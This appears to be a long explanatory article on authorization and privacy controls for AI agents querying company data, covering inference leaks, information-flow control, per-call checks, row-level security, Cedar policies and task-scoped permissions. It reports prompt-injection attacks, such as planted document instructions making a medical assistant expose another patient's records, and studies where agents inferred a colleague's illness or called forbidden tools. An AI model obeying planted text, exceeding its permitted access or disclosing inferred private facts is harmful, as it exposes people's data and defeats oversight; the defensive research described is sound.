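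Companies often remove names from data before sharing it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested how well this stops agents from identifying people. In one experiment, an agent received the film ratings of 1,000 unnamed people and a distorted copy of two ratings by one of them. GPT-5 picked the right person 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a matching method that specialists designed in 2008 and 53.3% for Claude 4.5.

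Another of their experiments is closer to Ana's case, because nobody asked the agents to identify anyone. The agents received two small tables that had one person in common and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7%, 5% and 0%, while the models' scores on the business task fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each rate comes from only 60 cases, and newer models may behave differently.

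The clues can also arrive in separate conversations. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 histories in which no single session revealed a sensitive fact about the user but the whole history did. They then asked agents for something ordinary that didn't require the fact, such as a message about changing a payment date. A small open model stated the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 22.9% when it received the full history instead.

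The researchers then replaced the names and codes that connected the stored records, but left the sensitive details visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. Much of the risk therefore came from the links between records, which a scan for sensitive words would miss. Having a second model check each answer against what the task allowed removed almost all the disclosures. But the tested model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, so these rates may not apply to a more capable agent.

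The queries an agent sends to outside services can also reveal something forbidden when combined. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested research agents that used both private company documents and the web. With one small model, an observer who saw only the web searches learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Training the model only to do better research made the leaks worse. When the training also penalized leaks, the rate fell to 6.5%, and the model's accuracy still rose from 48.7% to 58.1%.

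Ordinary replies carry the same risk. *InferPriv* (2026) reports that recipients could infer substantially more about a user from an assistant's replies than the replies stated. Privacy instructions reduced this leakage but did not eliminate it.

### Does tracking the data solve the problem?

Lahjouji and Colaco's survey rates nine groups of controls by which of six kinds of disclosure they address. It covers six places where an agent handles data, including databases, files, memory and messages between agents. Access control is mature and addresses most kinds of disclosure, but the survey does not rate it as addressing inference or combined disclosure.

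Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that only information-flow control covers both combined disclosure and inference across a session. It labels data when the agent reads it and restricts where labelled data may go. They recommend it to developers who can adopt only one advanced control.

The usual rule for combining labels casts doubt on that conclusion. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Daniel may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read something derived from both. *Flowsh* (2026) used the same rule in November.

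In the case of Daniel's illness, this rule lets Ana read what the agent concludes. If Lᵢ is the set of people who may read dᵢ, then the people who may read r are L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ. Ana may read the directory, the ticket and the calendar, so she belongs to every Lᵢ and therefore to the intersection. Two other designs have the same property. In *SPA* (2026), a check on combined inputs succeeds exactly when each input would pass alone. *Agenra* (2026) gives a combination the highest sensitivity of any of its inputs, so three facts marked "internal" produce a conclusion that is also marked "internal". These rules never treat a result as more secret than its inputs, but aggregation is a problem because a result can be.

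Information-flow control is still useful when the result goes to someone who lacks access to one of the facts behind it. It could stop the agent from posting Daniel's illness in a channel whose members can't see his calendar, or from including it in a web search. But it fails when one reader is allowed to see every fact, which is the case that defines the problem. Most of the evidence for the method also comes from work on prompt injection. With suitable policies, Costa and colleagues' system stopped every prompt injection attack in a standard benchmark, but those attacks did not involve combining permitted facts.

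The "only" in the survey's conclusion is also too strong, because the survey's table lists differential privacy, human oversight and some other controls as at least partly addressing both risks.

A company could add its own rules for dangerous combinations. For example, it could label any conclusion about an employee's absence as readable only by the personnel department. An old precedent is the Chinese Wall policy, which *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) places among the early policies on information flow. Under that policy, an adviser who has read one bank's files may not open a competitor's, so the decision depends on what the adviser has already seen. But somebody has to think of the dangerous combinations beforehand, and few people would have listed a staff directory, a support ticket and a calendar.

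### Purpose and context

Data-protection law approaches the problem by restricting what data can be used for. Article 5 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes, a rule called purpose limitation. The same article requires data minimisation, meaning the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

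Both principles apply even though Ana has permission to open every record. Daniel shared his calendar so that colleagues wouldn't book meetings on Tuesday mornings, and using it to explain why a customer was neglected is a different purpose. The agent also doesn't need information about his health to answer who looks after the account. The law protects health data especially strictly, even when an organization has only inferred it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a partner's name counts as specially protected data when it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation.

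These principles are hard to enforce in software because a database has no information about why somebody wants a record. Under purpose-based access control, the company records why it collected each kind of data, each request includes a purpose, and the system compares the two. Lahjouji and Colaco trace the idea to "Hippocratic databases", a proposal to store purpose and consent with the data. They also cite a system that applies purpose-based control across a data warehouse by automatically generating views that mask whatever the stated purpose doesn't cover.

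If Ana's request carried the purpose "customer retention", the agent could read usage figures and tickets but would see Daniel's calendar only as free or busy. Without the clinic's address, it could not have guessed his illness. This control also checks one read at a time, so it prevents a harmful combination only when at least one of the facts falls outside the purpose. It depends heavily on who states the purpose, because if the model chose it from Ana's wording, a vague question could lead to a purpose broad enough to cover almost anything.

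Under contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, sharing information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about and the kind of information. Daniel's doctor may tell a specialist about his cancer, but the sales agent may not tell Ana, even if she is allowed to see every record involved, because the norms apply to the answer itself.

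Turning such norms into a test is harder. *CI-Work* (2026) tests company agents by dividing the entries they retrieve into those essential to the task, which the agent should pass on, and those that would violate privacy norms if the recipient saw them, which it should withhold. But this method can miss a conclusion that appears in no single entry. Daniel's ticket and calendar might each look acceptable but together reveal his cancer, which has no entry of its own. In daily use, a company would also need a person or another model to sort the entries for each new question.

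For a routine question like Ana's, the company could avoid some of this judgment by fixing the form of the answer. The agent would fill in a table with the customer's name, a warning sign from a short list and the name of the colleague to contact. The table would have no field for Daniel's health, so Ana wouldn't learn why nobody had called her customers, but she would know who was covering for him. Costa and colleagues use a similar restriction when a separate model, which has no tools, extracts values from hidden data in a set format.

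## Checking every call before it runs

Suppose Ana manages the north region and Ben manages the south. She asks about "my customers", and her agent prepares this call to the customer database:

```
search_customers(region = "south", columns = ["name", "renewal_date"], max_rows = 200)
```

Ana's token lets her read customer records, the agent is supposed to use this tool, and every argument has the right format. The only mistake is the word "south". If the tool reaches the database through a service account, Ana receives Ben's customer records.

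Per-call authorization can catch this mistake because it decides, just before a call runs, whether this user may make this call with these argument values. Capability gating, which decides in advance which tools an agent may use, would miss it because Ana needs the same tool for her own region. A format check would also miss it, since "south" is a valid region name.

Instagram's account recovery system lacked a check of this kind in 2026. Locked-out users could ask an AI-assisted support tool to email them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the system failed to verify that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account, so it sent links to people who didn't own the accounts. The recipients could then take over any account without two-factor authentication and gain access to its private messages. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach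 Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

Meta disabled the tool that day, cancelled the outstanding links, and made the owners of affected accounts verify themselves before logging in again. It says the AI tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in a separate code path, whereas this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) describes hackers tricking the chatbot. Either way, the system needed to compare one argument, the email address, with a record that the person asking couldn't change. Capability gating could have prevented the thefts only by shutting the service down, because sending reset links was the tool's job.

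### Where the user's identity comes from

A check on a user's region works only if the user's identity comes from the signed-in session, which the login system creates and the model can't alter. Suppose the search tool had a "user" argument instead, and the model filled in "ben" by mistake when Ana asked a question. The check would correctly find that Ben may see the south, and Ana would get his customers.

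The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the problem. A patient could log in and ask about his own records, but the tool that fetched them accepted any patient number the model gave it. When he asked about another patient, the assistant returned that patient's records. After Quarkslab told the model to access only the logged-in patient's records, it refused the same request, but instructions planted in a document still exposed the other patient's records.

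Quarkslab fixed this by changing the tool to read the patient's identity from the session and reject any other patient number. A shorter version doesn't take a patient number as an argument, so the model can't supply the wrong one. After the fix, the planted instructions failed even with the original, weaker prompt. The demonstration used one model from 2024, but the fix doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

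Ana's company could do the same by offering a tool called "my_customers" with no region argument, since Ana only needs her own accounts. But a finance director who is allowed to see every region has to be able to choose one, so her tool needs the argument and a check on its value.

AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, keeps information from the user's signed token separate from information in the model's call. AWS's *Schema constraints* specifies that the user's ID comes from the token. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount. The customer's tier comes from the token, so the model can't change it, but the order quantity comes from the model's call, so a rule has to limit it. In another AWS example, the login system writes an employee's department into the token at sign-in. Ana's region could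 be stored there too, but it would be out of date if she changed regions before the token expired.

### One decision from start to finish

The enforcement point treats the model's call as a proposal. It takes Ana's identity from the session, looks up the rule for the tool, and compares each argument with what the rule allows. For a search like Ana's, the procedure could look like this:

```
function check_read(call, session):
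    try:
        user = verify(session.token)        # never taken from the call
        rule = rules.find(call.tool)
        args = call.arguments

        if rule is missing:                              return DENY
        if args.region not in regions_of(user):          return DENY
        if args.columns is missing or empty:             return DENY
        if any of args.columns not in rule.columns:      return DENY
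        if args.max_rows is not a whole number from 1 to 500:

return DENY
        return ALLOW
    on any error:
        return DENY
```

For Ana, `regions_of(user)` returns only "north", so a call with the region "south" fails the check and never reaches the database. The check also refuses a call with no region, because the missing value isn't in the list. Without the check, that unfiltered query would have fetched 40,000 records through a service account.

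The last two lines matter because the check can fail. If the service that stores everyone's regions is down, the procedure can't check whether Ana may see data for the south. Allowing the call would remove the protection during every outage. Denying it makes Ana wait for her answer, which is a smaller harm when the agent is only reading data.

The software must also run exactly the call it checked. If it fills in defaults or lets the model revise an argument after the check, it sends a different request from the one it authorized.

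The procedure doesn't check whether Ana's question requires a particular column. If the rule lets regional managers read negotiated discounts, the agent may fetch them for every question a regional manager asks.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that passes the model's calls to tools and returns the results. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined public code for three frameworks in June: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic checked whether each framework compared a call's argument values with a policy before running the call, and refused calls that failed.

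All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none makes this comparison by default. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can require a person to approve the call first. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use a key with restricted access. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or web address the model supplies.

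Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability in the frameworks, and the default is defensible, because LangChain can't determine that Ana manages the north. It becomes dangerous when a developer assumes that choosing the tools takes care of authorization. Stripe's own servers may make further checks that the audit wouldn't show, because it covers only public code.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which runs between the model and the tools. A call passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

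- The company's policy includes the tool.
- Every restricted argument has an approved value.
- Any payment is a real number between zero and a set ceiling.
- A call that changes something carries a key that prevents accidental repeats, if the policy requires one.

An operator writes the policy, and the model cannot change it. The main demonstration used a fixed call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. LangChain ran the call, but ScopeGate refused it because the account wasn't on the merchant's list.

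ScopeGate also refused all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a prepared set. These tests had exposed a fault in an earlier version, whose check against the payment ceiling accepted an amount that wasn't a number. In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and had 40 turns to get an unauthorized call through. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in its main test of normal use, but ten is too few to show that it rarely refuses legitimate calls. A control that wrongly refused one legitimate call in four would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

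The tests mostly concern simulated payments, which suit this method better than searches do because a merchant has a few known payout accounts and a refund has an obvious maximum. The right region for a search depends on who is asking, but ScopeGate's published procedure attaches the approved values to the tool, so Ana and Ben would need separate policies or a lookup like `regions_of`. The approved values also stay fixed for the whole conversation. This protects them from tampering, but a long-running agent could keep using Ana's old region after she moves.

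Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attacks in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, running 12 experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In one, the agent's job was to summarize a report, but hostile instructions also asked for a protected file. Agents on all four frameworks read the file, because they had a tool that could open it and nothing limited that tool to the task. In another, a file's location changed after the software approved it but before the agent read the file, and agents on all four frameworks read the wrong file.

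Checking the final location of each file, or confining the agent to a sandbox, kept agents in all four frameworks inside the permitted folder. In a separate experiment, LangChain's agent accepted malicious commands, but an approval step blocked them before they ran. The researchers used one older model, GPT-4o mini, and did not test external policy engines. The results apply to the particular setups tested, so they are a poor basis for ranking the frameworks.

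### Instructions, tool lists and evidence from searches

Telling a model in its prompt which tools it may use is not a reliable substitute for these checks. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested this approach with 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool was always forbidden. The prompt named every permitted tool and ruled out the rest. Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37.0%. When a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the list the model saw, the rate was zero because the model could no longer choose them.

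The test forced the models to call a tool, so they couldn't refuse. In a separate test that let them decline requests the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases with the prompt alone. The 11.5% figure may therefore exaggerate how often the model would break the rule in ordinary use. Removing tools from the list is still the stronger protection, and Uppala's gateway also rechecks the tool when the agent calls it, in case the model names one it was never shown. But this is capability gating, so it would still allow Ana's search of the south.

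*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to Ana's case. It describes a system with an enforcement point between the agent and the data. The enforcement point can refuse a call, add a filter or a row limit before the query runs, and remove records or fields from the result before the model reads it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, which uses a version of the system in its own product.

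They tested it on 71 tasks using simulated copies of Jira, which tracks software work, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. The agents ran on four models and had six written rules for handling data. This table compares the rules alone with the rules plus the enforcement point:

| Outcome | Written rules only | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
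| A forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any recorded security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent fulfilled the request | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent fulfilled permitted work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Some scenarios had more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, enforcement reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

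Much of the fall in fulfilled requests was intentional. The policy denied ten tasks and held two for approval, and none of these twelve counted as fulfilled. Agents completed 71.7% of the work on the 54 tasks where enforcement changed the call or its result, and 90.0% on the five where it changed neither. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often such a system would obstruct ordinary work.

The written rules mainly reduced leaks in the agents' final answers. An exact protected value appeared in 27.5% of answers without the rules and 3.7% with them. But protected data reached the model almost as often, in 55.1% of runs without the rules and 52.1% with them. Having another model review the answers also came too late, because protected data could already have reached the first model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of runs with a reviewer still had a security failure, while none did with the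 enforcement point.

With written rules alone, the failure rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 61.9%. Also limiting which records the agent could reach lowered it only to 53.3%, because permitted records still contained sensitive fields. Removing those fields lowered the rate to 30.6%, and hiding further values and blocking certain changes lowered it to 11.4%. It reached zero only when the system also removed secrets from free text. The researchers chose tasks in which protected data was present, so the rates would be lower in most offices, but Ana's company would still need to check columns as well as regions.

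The checks still let some information through. In one run, the agent couldn't read a hidden email address, but it could filter on that field and count the matching records. The counts revealed parts of the address, much as two permitted averages can reveal a salary. Forbidding every filter on a hidden field would also block legitimate rules that use such fields to select rows. Millstone and colleagues suggest less exact counts or a minimum group size, but tested neither.

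### Where to put the check

The same rule can work well in one place and poorly in another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compare six positions for an enforcement point. Four of them matter most for an agent that answers questions from company data:

| Position | What it can see | What can go around it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
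| Agent's software | Ana's question, earlier steps and the proposed call | Any program that connects to the data by another route | Well under a millisecond for a simple rule |
| Gateway between agents and tools | The token, tool name and arguments | Direct connections to a tool server | From hundredths of a millisecond to a few milliseconds, plus the network |
| Tool server | The token, the arguments and what they mean in that system | Other tools or copies of the same data | Similar, plus any lookup of the user's permissions |
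| Data system, with row-level security | The database user and every row | Exempt accounts, and copies without the same rule | Part of the query, so it depends on the rule and the table |

A check close to the model has more information about the task, but a check close to the data is harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant that is asked to summarize the week's meetings and then tries to email salary information outside the company. The assistant's own software can detect that nobody asked for an email. A gateway in front of the email system may receive only a valid token and an outside address, so it has to block all outside email or let this message through.

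If the database accepts direct connections, a thief with the service account's key can bypass both the agent and the gateway. A company that relies on a gateway therefore has to make its tool servers refuse calls from anywhere else.

Checks based on fixed rules rarely take long enough to justify skipping them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds for a decision at a local gateway, and cites 53 milliseconds for a system that queries a cloud registry. Uppala's gateway took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to prepare the list of permitted tools, mostly because of a database lookup. That test ran on a single machine, so a busy company network would add more time.

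Asking another model to judge the call takes much longer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports about 0.0026 milliseconds for a rule check and about 190 milliseconds for a full check by a guardrail model. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports roughly 200 to 2,200 milliseconds for model-based checks. If Ana's agent makes 20 calls one after another, cloud lookups at 53 milliseconds each add about a second to her wait, while these model-based checks add 4 to 44 seconds. Saving a permanent record of each decision typically takes about four milliseconds in the same tests.

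### Row-level security

With row-level security, the database itself adds a condition to every query. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the company could keep a table of who may see each account and write this rule:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY permitted_accounts ON customers
  FOR SELECT
  USING (id IN (SELECT account_id FROM account_access
                WHERE username = current_user));
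```

If Ana's agent connects under her database account, a query for the whole table returns only her 120 customers. The database applies this limit whether the query comes from the agent, a spreadsheet or a script, and the limit doesn't depend on the model writing the right filter.

The rule works only if the database can identify Ana. With a shared service account, `current_user` is the agent's name, and everyone gets the same rows. A trusted server can pass Ana's name to the database instead, but the SQL the model writes must not be able to change that name. PostgreSQL also exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner, so an agent that connects as the owner would see all 40,000 accounts. The data warehouse needs its own rule, because copying a table there doesn't necessarily copy its protection.

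Row-level security can also return incomplete results without an error. Eighteen of Ana's customers have offices in both regions, so her agent's search of the south would return those 18, and the agent might tell her that the south has only 18 customers. Millstone and colleagues note the same risk with filtered results, and add that a warning about missing records can reveal that protected data exists. A per-call check would refuse the search, which gives the agent a reason to correct the region. Using both gives Ana a clearer answer and still protects the other accounts if the per-call check fails.

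### Relationships and policy languages

The function `regions_of` requires a good deal of work, because the company has to record who manages what and keep that record up to date. Roles alone are too broad, since a rule such as "regional managers may read customers" would let Ana read the whole table. Comparing attributes, such as her region and the region in the call, works for her search but is awkward for customers that belong to two regions.

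Relationship-based systems store the connections themselves. The best known is Zanzibar, which Google described in 2019 and uses for services such as Drive and YouTube. In a system of this kind, the company could record these facts:

- Ana manages the north region.
- Account 31,207 belongs to the north region.
- A region's manager may read the accounts that belong to it.

The system decides whether Ana may read account 31,207 by following the links from her to the region and from the region to the account. If the customer opens an office in the south, the company adds one link and Ben gains access too. When Ana changes regions, the company replaces one link instead of editing 120 permissions.

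Zanzibar is also designed to prevent a check from using permissions older than the content they protect. If a manager removes Ana from a file and then adds a page about a legal dispute, a check on the new page must take her removal into account. Google reported that 95% of checks took less than 10 milliseconds. That is fast enough for one account, but 40,000 checks at 10 milliseconds each would take almost seven minutes if they ran one after another. For a search, it is better to find the accounts or regions that Ana may see and put them in the query. Surapani and colleagues point out that relationships also can't show whether a series of permitted calls still serves the user's original purpose.

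A policy language states the rule itself. Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed, is already in use on agent platforms. A rule for Ana's search could read:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CustomerTool__search_customers",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("region") &&
  context.input has region &&
  context.input.region == principal.getTag("region") &&
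  context.input has max_rows &&
  context.input.max_rows <= 500
};
```

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the tags come from the user's token and the input values come from the tool call. The rule lets Ana search the north and Ben search the south, so the company doesn't need a separate rule for each manager. Cedar blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it, regardless of their order.

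Cedar also leaves out loops and some other features of ordinary programming languages, which lets software analyse a set of rules mathematically. In one of AWS's examples, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and a developer changes it to block them only on orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits a discounted order for 73 items that the old one refused, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. The analysis reports that the new rule is more permissive.

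AWS made these controls generally available in AgentCore in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, AWS, 2026). The gateway checks each call outside the agent's code and hides any tool that the rules would always refuse. A developer can also put the check in the agent's own code. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* shows this in Strands Agents, a framework that can evaluate Cedar rules before every tool call.

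A rule that checks one call at a time can't stop an agent from making ten searches of 500 rows each. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also depend on earlier events in the session. With it, the company could limit the number of searches as well as the size of each one. The analysis software still couldn't detect that 500 rows was far too many for a manager with 120 accounts, or that somebody had entered the wrong region for Ana.

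## Who writes the rules, and when a person must approve

Before the agent makes its first call, the checks need a list of the tools, rows and columns it may use to answer Ana's question, "Which of my customers are likely to leave, and who looks after them?" Administrators can write the list in advance, Ana can choose it herself, or a model can derive it from her question.

Administrators know who manages which region and which records are off limits, and their rules apply however Ana words her question. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without role-based limits may reach data it shouldn't access, because no single person approves each step. But administrators can't foresee every question. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a $500 payment limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100.

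Ana knows what she wants to find out, but she may not know which systems hold the answer, and she shouldn't be able to grant herself access to a colleague's sick leave records. A model can write a new rule for each question within seconds, but it can misread the question, and planted text can mislead it.

### Permissions attached to the data

AC4A is a framework for enforcing permissions, whoever writes them. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach each permission to a piece of data instead of a tool. An application arranges its data in a hierarchy. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines a place in the hierarchy with an action:

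```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

This lets the agent read every day in June 2026, but not read July or add an event. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar works out which permissions the call's arguments require. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and blocks the call if any are left over. For example, if the agent asks for 1 June to 10 July, the first ten days of July are left over, so the call fails.

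AC4A's protection depends on the calendar's function, which decides what permission each call needs. For a call that reads 1 January to 15 February, the function could require permission for those 46 days or for all of January and February. Requiring both full months is safe, but the user has to grant more access than the call needs. If the function mistakenly required permission only for January, AC4A would let the agent read the first half of February without permission.

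Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with GPT-5.4-mini. In a game of tic-tac-toe, an agent with read permission could list past games but not delete them. In a longer example, the agent had to find a free date, book a flight and pay. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, it couldn't read July or add an event on 29 June. AC4A also blocked the booking until the user granted permission to create one for that flight, and then blocked the agent from reading the credit card details. The same permissions worked when the agent used websites, where AC4A hid the parts of each page the agent wasn't allowed to see. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, so the case studies show how the mechanism works, not how often it would stop an attack or block legitimate work.

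Ana's company could arrange its customer data by region, account and field. If the customer database and the data warehouse used the same hierarchy, one permission would cover both, unlike a rule written for a single tool. The agent then couldn't get around a refusal by searching the warehouse's copy.

Sharma and Grossman leave open which permissions a task should have and how long they should last. In AC4A, permissions last until somebody removes them. If a user lets the agent change one meeting on a certain date, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another meeting that day.

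### Three ways to derive permissions from a task

MiniScope builds on the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, have the agent submit a plan of its calls. A solver then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

minimize Σ cost(v) × x(v), with at least one suitable scope for every call.

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and a scope's weight is the number of operations it permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a higher total weight. Suppose one call works with scope A, which permits three operations, or scope B, which permits four, while another call works only with B. Picking separately selects both scopes, for a total weight of 7, while the solver selects only B, for a weight of 4. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations work with more than one scope.

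MiniScope asks the user to approve any new permission scopes, then blocks API calls outside the approved ones. In tests using invented requests for ten real applications, it added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. When models chose the scopes instead, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best set 70% to 83% of the time, while Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B did so only 20% to 34% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only read access but requested permission to change and delete emails.

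The solver's answer depends on how the scopes are weighted. By default, it prefers a scope with one operation that returns everybody's sick leave to a staff directory scope with five harmless operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best set. MiniScope also doesn't restrict argument values within a scope, so it would let Ana's agent search the south.

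PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, does check argument values. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. Each bank uses its own model to translate the request into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the call that the bank should expect.
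3. Citi returns a balance of $1,200 with a digital signature, which prevents the agent from altering the figure.
4. Chase calculates a quarter of $1,200 and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them. PAuth stopped all 634 calls to ask the user for approval. When the requests spelled out every detail, all 100 tasks ran without extra approval, but with the original wording only 71 of them did. The main model was GPT-4.1, and three other models gave correct translations on parts of the test. Translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task.

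Ana's question is harder because it doesn't define "likely to leave". PAuth assumes an unambiguous request, such as "List the accounts I manage whose weekly use has fallen by more than 30% in the last 90 days." The agent could suggest this wording and ask Ana to confirm it. Every participating server would then see her request, including any that outside companies run.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the agent learns more. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first rule allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user on Slack, so a model proposes also allowing the tools that read email and post messages.

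Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules allow, and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new rules allow nothing extra, and Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise it requires approval. Adding the email and Slack tools therefore needs approval, but limiting Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't. A solver makes the comparison for all possible argument values, so the model can't pass off an expansion as a restriction. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this misleads the model into proposing a tool for sending email, somebody still has to approve it.

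Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether planted text can divert agents from office, travel and banking tasks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the results don't depend on a careful user. When a reviewer rejected inappropriate rules, the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions.

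### Whether a model should set the limits

The main objection to rules like Progent's is that a model shouldn't define its own limits if it can be misled. Sharma and Grossman warn that planted text could manipulate a model that writes permissions. They consider AC4A's YOLO mode, in which a model grants whatever permissions the agent lacks, insecure. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate avoids the problem by accepting rules only from an operator. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes both approaches because rules written by hand are prone to error and Progent's updates may loosen the limits after the model reads hostile text.

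One response is to set the rules before the model reads any outside text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents by setting a limit for the whole task before project files or tool results are available. Progent's results support this approach. Its initial rules, based only on the user's request and the list of tools, were enough to cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

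But the request itself may contain outside text. Ana might paste a customer's email into her question, and the model would read any planted instruction along with her words. Zhu and colleagues therefore trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that, in PAuth, a manipulated prompt could contain a request for more than the user intended.

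A request may also leave out information the agent needs. Nobody could have written the full rules for the to-do list without opening the email. Either the agent then has to stop, or somebody has to expand its permissions based on text that an outsider may have written.

The model can also misread an honest request. If it takes "my customers" to mean the whole region's history, the enforcement point will let the agent fetch too much. Granting extra permissions as a precaution can do harm, because agents tend to use them, as the OverAct tests found.

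Finally, the user may ask for more than they are allowed. Shi and colleagues assume that the user means no harm, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for an agent that serves a whole company. If Ana asks for a colleague's salary, a rule that accurately reflects her request will let the agent read it.

To deal with this, administrators can set an outer limit and let the model choose permissions only within it. Progent supports fixed rules that task-specific rules can't override. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar combination of limits for each role, a model that classifies the task, and a list of permissions that an agent may never hold together. Such a list could stop the sales agent from having access to support tickets and colleagues' calendars at the same time, which would have kept it from guessing Daniel's illness.

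### Letting reads through unchecked

Strict rules can block ordinary work. Shavit (2026) measured this in November in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. In the study, GPT-5.2 writes a plan from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads anything. The plan lists the permitted tools, some limits on their arguments, and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan. Writing the plan takes about 3.6 seconds per task, and each check takes about 5.7 microseconds.

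On AgentDojo, the full audit reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. It blocked some of these calls and held others for review. At least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

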